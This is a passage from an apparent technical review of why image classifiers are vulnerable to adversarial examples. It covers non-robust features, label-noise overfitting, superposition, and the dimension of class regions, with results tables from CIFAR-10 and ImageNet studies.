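Imperfect optimisation explains little of the remaining error under attack on CIFAR-10. The network trained by Schmidt and colleagues already fitted its training images under attack, so solving the inner problem better could have improved little on those images. Pan's results support this. A ResNet-18 reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack whether it was trained with a carefully stabilised one-step attack or with PGD and averaged weights. Under a separate suite of strong attacks, the two methods reached 50.4% and 50.5%. The original prediction that training needs a strong attack therefore holds only in a weaker form. A one-step attack can be enough for training if a multi-step attack is used to check for collapse.

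The prediction about capacity held, but extra capacity helps only with enough data. Data made the largest difference after 2020, and their quality still matters. In the scaling law, the loss that remains at unlimited scale is 0.56 with images from one of the best generators and would be 0.48 with perfect images. An alternative formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments gives a smaller improvement, from 0.55 to 0.52.

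The perturbation set accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it. Of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack, it misclassified about 630 even without an attack, and 727 were invalid. Even if the two groups don't overlap, about 1,270 images remain, or almost 13% of the test set. The network classifies these correctly when they are unaltered but not when they are attacked, even though the attacked versions still show the right object. Removing every invalid image from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

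## Why standard training leaves networks fragile

The dot-product argument explains why a network that adds up many small contributions is easy to attack, but not why standard training produces such a network instead of one that relies on a few large contributions. Since 2019, researchers have looked for the reason in the training data and in how networks store what they learn. Most of their answers keep the linear calculation and also explain where the weights come from.

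### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, traces networks' fragility to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust.

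The weak features that Tsipras and colleagues invented for their theorem are non-robust in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether real photographs contain such features too.

They used PGD to change each training image slightly, until a standard network assigned it a target label. They then trained a new network on the changed images with their target labels. In one version they chose the targets at random. In another they used the next class in the list, so every picture of a dog was labelled "frog". On CIFAR-10 the changes had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, or about two of the 255 steps per colour value if spread evenly, so a person would see only wrongly labelled pictures. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups many of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and insect.

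| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned from the visible content of the next-class images would label every dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. The second network's accuracy of 43.7% means that it learned something from the tiny changes that also helps to classify unaltered photographs. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped the second one recognise real frogs.

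With random labels, the network could instead have learned from small changes to robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature useless for prediction, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each assigned label makes it slightly predictive again. This can't happen with next-class labels, because the feature still strongly indicates the original class and the shift is too small to reverse it. The 43.7% result is therefore more informative, although it is lower.

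### Training images without the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the robust network does not use still came from the random image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network. The table gives test results under ℓ2 attacks.

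| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched by a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacked images, yet it withstood far more attacks than the one in the first row. Both networks had the same kind of units and the same number of inputs, so the difference is hard to explain if fragility follows from near-linear units and high dimension alone.

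The procedure doesn't replace adversarial training, since it needs an adversarially trained network and loses much of that network's robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. They measured 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 ε of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.4% in one ℓ∞ test at ε = 4/255. They conclude that the data can't be the only source of fragility. Engstrom and colleagues had said the same of their own results.

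### Why useful features can be fragile

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which each class follows a normal distribution and the most accurate classifier is linear. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. Both directions separate the classes equally well, because each mean is two standard deviations from zero in either direction. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the first class's mean divided by the variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40.

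| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | ℓ2 change that brings an average example to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 4 and 40 | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| Nearest-centroid | 1 and 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.0 |

The second direction is useful because the examples vary so little along it, which is also why a small change reverses it. The attack is a step along the weights, as in the dot-product argument. The boundary is also tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new examples, so overfitting can't be the cause. Ilyas and colleagues prove that training this model against an ℓ2 attacker acts as if every direction had extra variance, which moves the weights towards those in the second row.

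On this account, a better optimiser or a different type of unit shouldn't remove adversarial examples, because the non-robust features would still improve accuracy. A defence has to change the training objective or the data so that the network doesn't use those features, and the network loses some accuracy if no other features carry the same information. It should also need more training images, as Schmidt and colleagues found, because it learns less from each one.

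The account explains transfer without assuming that all networks resemble one linear classifier. Two networks trained on the same kind of data pick up many of the same non-robust features, even if they compute them differently, so a change that reverses those features fools both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were given standard training instead.

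### Adversarial examples without useful features

These experiments don't show that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built some that don't. The attack is designed to find changes that fool one network but not ten others. It takes gradient steps to lower the target network's loss on a chosen wrong label and the other networks' average loss on the correct label. The table compares it with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last two columns give results for a new network trained on attacked images with next-class labels.

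| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a separately trained network | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools its target almost every time, but another network trained on the altered images learns nothing useful from the changes. It learns from the visible content instead and labels dogs as frogs. Even with PGD, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden features at this ε. With larger ℓ2 changes, it followed the hidden features more often, choosing the correct label 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3% of the time, so which signal has more influence depends on the attack.

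Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since changes that carry no useful features don't fool other networks. That seems right, but it leaves the non-transferable examples unexplained. Such examples might remain even if a network used no non-robust features.

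Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fragility comes from overfitting. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel, even in 3,072 dimensions. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

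Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several in MNIST and CIFAR, and robustly trained networks failed to fit some of them. But removing wrong labels wasn't enough to make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that standard training also tends to produce simple decision boundaries, which can be less robust than the more complex ones from adversarial training.

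### Whether other learners use the same features

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are real properties of images. If they were, they argue, methods that learn without labels should benefit from them too. They trained networks to match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation. On CIFAR-10 images stripped down to non-robust features, the worst-performing method reached only 31% of its accuracy on ordinary images. With robust features, the lowest figure was 79%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

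This narrows the 2019 claim without refuting it, because a useful feature is defined only in terms of the label, and a pattern can predict labels well without helping to fill in a missing patch. The result matters more for transfer. Adversarial examples transferred easily between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained to match altered copies of an image. What a network learns from an image therefore depends on the training task as well as the data, and it is hard to see why a linear classifier shared by all networks would stop being shared when the task changes.

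### Superposition

Another line of research studies how networks store what they learn. It uses "feature" in a different sense, to mean a direction in a network's hidden activations that represents some property of the input. A layer with d units can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than d features by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. For instance, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using a last hidden layer of 512 units.

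Overlap causes interference. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over the other features i.

On ordinary inputs only a few features are active at once, so the summed effect of their overlaps stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing each sign so that they all push the sum in the same direction. This is the dot-product argument with overlaps between features in place of the weights on pixels.

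A small linear network shows the effect. Its input is the evidence for each of four classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two hidden units, so it stores classes 1 to 4 as four directions in a plane: right, up, left and down. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, so the score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3.

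| | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | class 1 |
| After changes of 0.03 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.46 | class 2 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the new prediction is wrong. Half of the shift comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. With four hidden units, the network could store the classes separately. An attacker could then change the prediction only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1, which would also change the correct label.

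Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran this kind of experiment with up to 90 classes. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each ε they tried produced no adversarial example. With a fixed number of units, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. Every network in the main experiments was linear, so linearity alone can't explain why some were fragile. Tanay and Griffin made the same objection, but in this setting the additional cause is known.

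Another of their results is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it seems. For an ℓ2 attacker, they show that the change that best raises class k over class j is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W maps inputs to hidden units and the w's are the directions the network uses to score the classes. The changes PGD found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. But Wᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the input gradient of the difference between the two scores. In a linear network that gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD would follow it closely with or without superposition.

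When Stevinson and colleagues used statistically independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When they made the evidence for neighbouring classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and transfer rose to 98%. Linear networks that solve the same problem with over 95% accuracy therefore needn't share adversarial examples, contrary to what the 2014 account of transfer suggests. They share them when correlations in the data leave only one good way to arrange the features.

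### How much superposition explains in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how strongly an attack would push towards each class other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual attacks when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class.

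This measures which other classes an attack disturbs, not how small a change is enough for the attack to succeed. CIFAR-10 networks with standard training and no narrow layer are very fragile, so overlap between class directions in the last layer can't be the main reason for their fragility. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but nobody knows in advance which features to look for there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say that other causes may matter more in networks with spare capacity.

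Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. A network can represent more features when fewer are active at once, so they controlled superposition by varying the share of active inputs. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training similar networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was half as large in the robust one. Superposition and robustness therefore affect each other in this toy problem, though the networks reconstruct inputs rather than classify them.

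Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. It rebuilt activations more accurately for ResNet18s with stronger adversarial training, as expected if their features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap.

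The autoencoders also showed that attacks activate extra features. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, an FGSM example 128 and a PGD example 351. The PGD result is consistent with an attack that works by interference, which should activate many features. The small increase under FGSM suggests that a single linear step doesn't reach the interactions deep in the network that PGD exploits.

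If superposition is the main cause, a robust network can store fewer features because it has to keep them apart. Larger networks should then be easier to make robust, and they are, though mainly when researchers also have enough training images. Superposition also suggests that compressing a network's representation into fewer directions may make the network more fragile. In the transformers without a narrow layer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of directions needed to describe the last hidden layer from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Tanay and Griffin found that a weight penalty protects a linear classifier, so such penalties may help some models and hurt others.

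### The size of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class region as all possible images that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%, whether or not they resemble anything. To sample from this region, they start from pure noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

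They measure the region's dimension mainly by the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the rest, it is 3.6.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. It was about 10 for the natural images of a class, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had regions of over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, showed the same pattern. The images it matched to a string of random letters varied in as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", and both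 sets looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image of a dog into the region for cats. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Random images were also further from the region in networks where its dimension was lower. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, many times that of natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these three regions were recognisable as the animals.

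### Correlation and cause

The correlation doesn't establish that large regions make networks fragile. Adversarial training made nearly all of the 18 networks robust, and it could lower the dimension as a side effect. Sampling may also explain part of the link. Pure noise varies almost equally in every direction. A slight change to it is enough for a fragile network to label it confidently, so that network's samples remain almost pure noise and their ratio stays near the maximum. Samples for a robust network have to move further, so dimension and distance partly measure the same thing.

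To support the causal claim, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. As the ellipsoid's dimension grows from a few to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. This is the direction the claim predicts, but an attack at ε = 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, so the model doesn't by itself produce adversarial examples.

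A robust classifier can also have huge regions, so high dimension doesn't always imply fragility. For Nakkiran's black and white images, a linear classifier that measures average brightness labels every sufficiently bright image "white", whatever its pattern, so the "white" region extends in nearly all 3,072 dimensions. That region passes close to random noise but stays far from the black images, so no small change turns a black image into a white one. Salvatore and colleagues found that, in their own networks, the distances from noise and from natural images rise and fall together, so the measure may work well for the networks people actually train.

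The linear account also implies enormous class regions, because a linear score depends on only one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that their networks classified noise confidently. The new measurements add a way to compare networks that are far from linear, and a goal for training. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, no defence can succeed until the dimension of class regions falls to roughly that of natural images. The direct test would be to train a network to have smaller class regions without using attacked images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for curvature, and then measure its robust accuracy.
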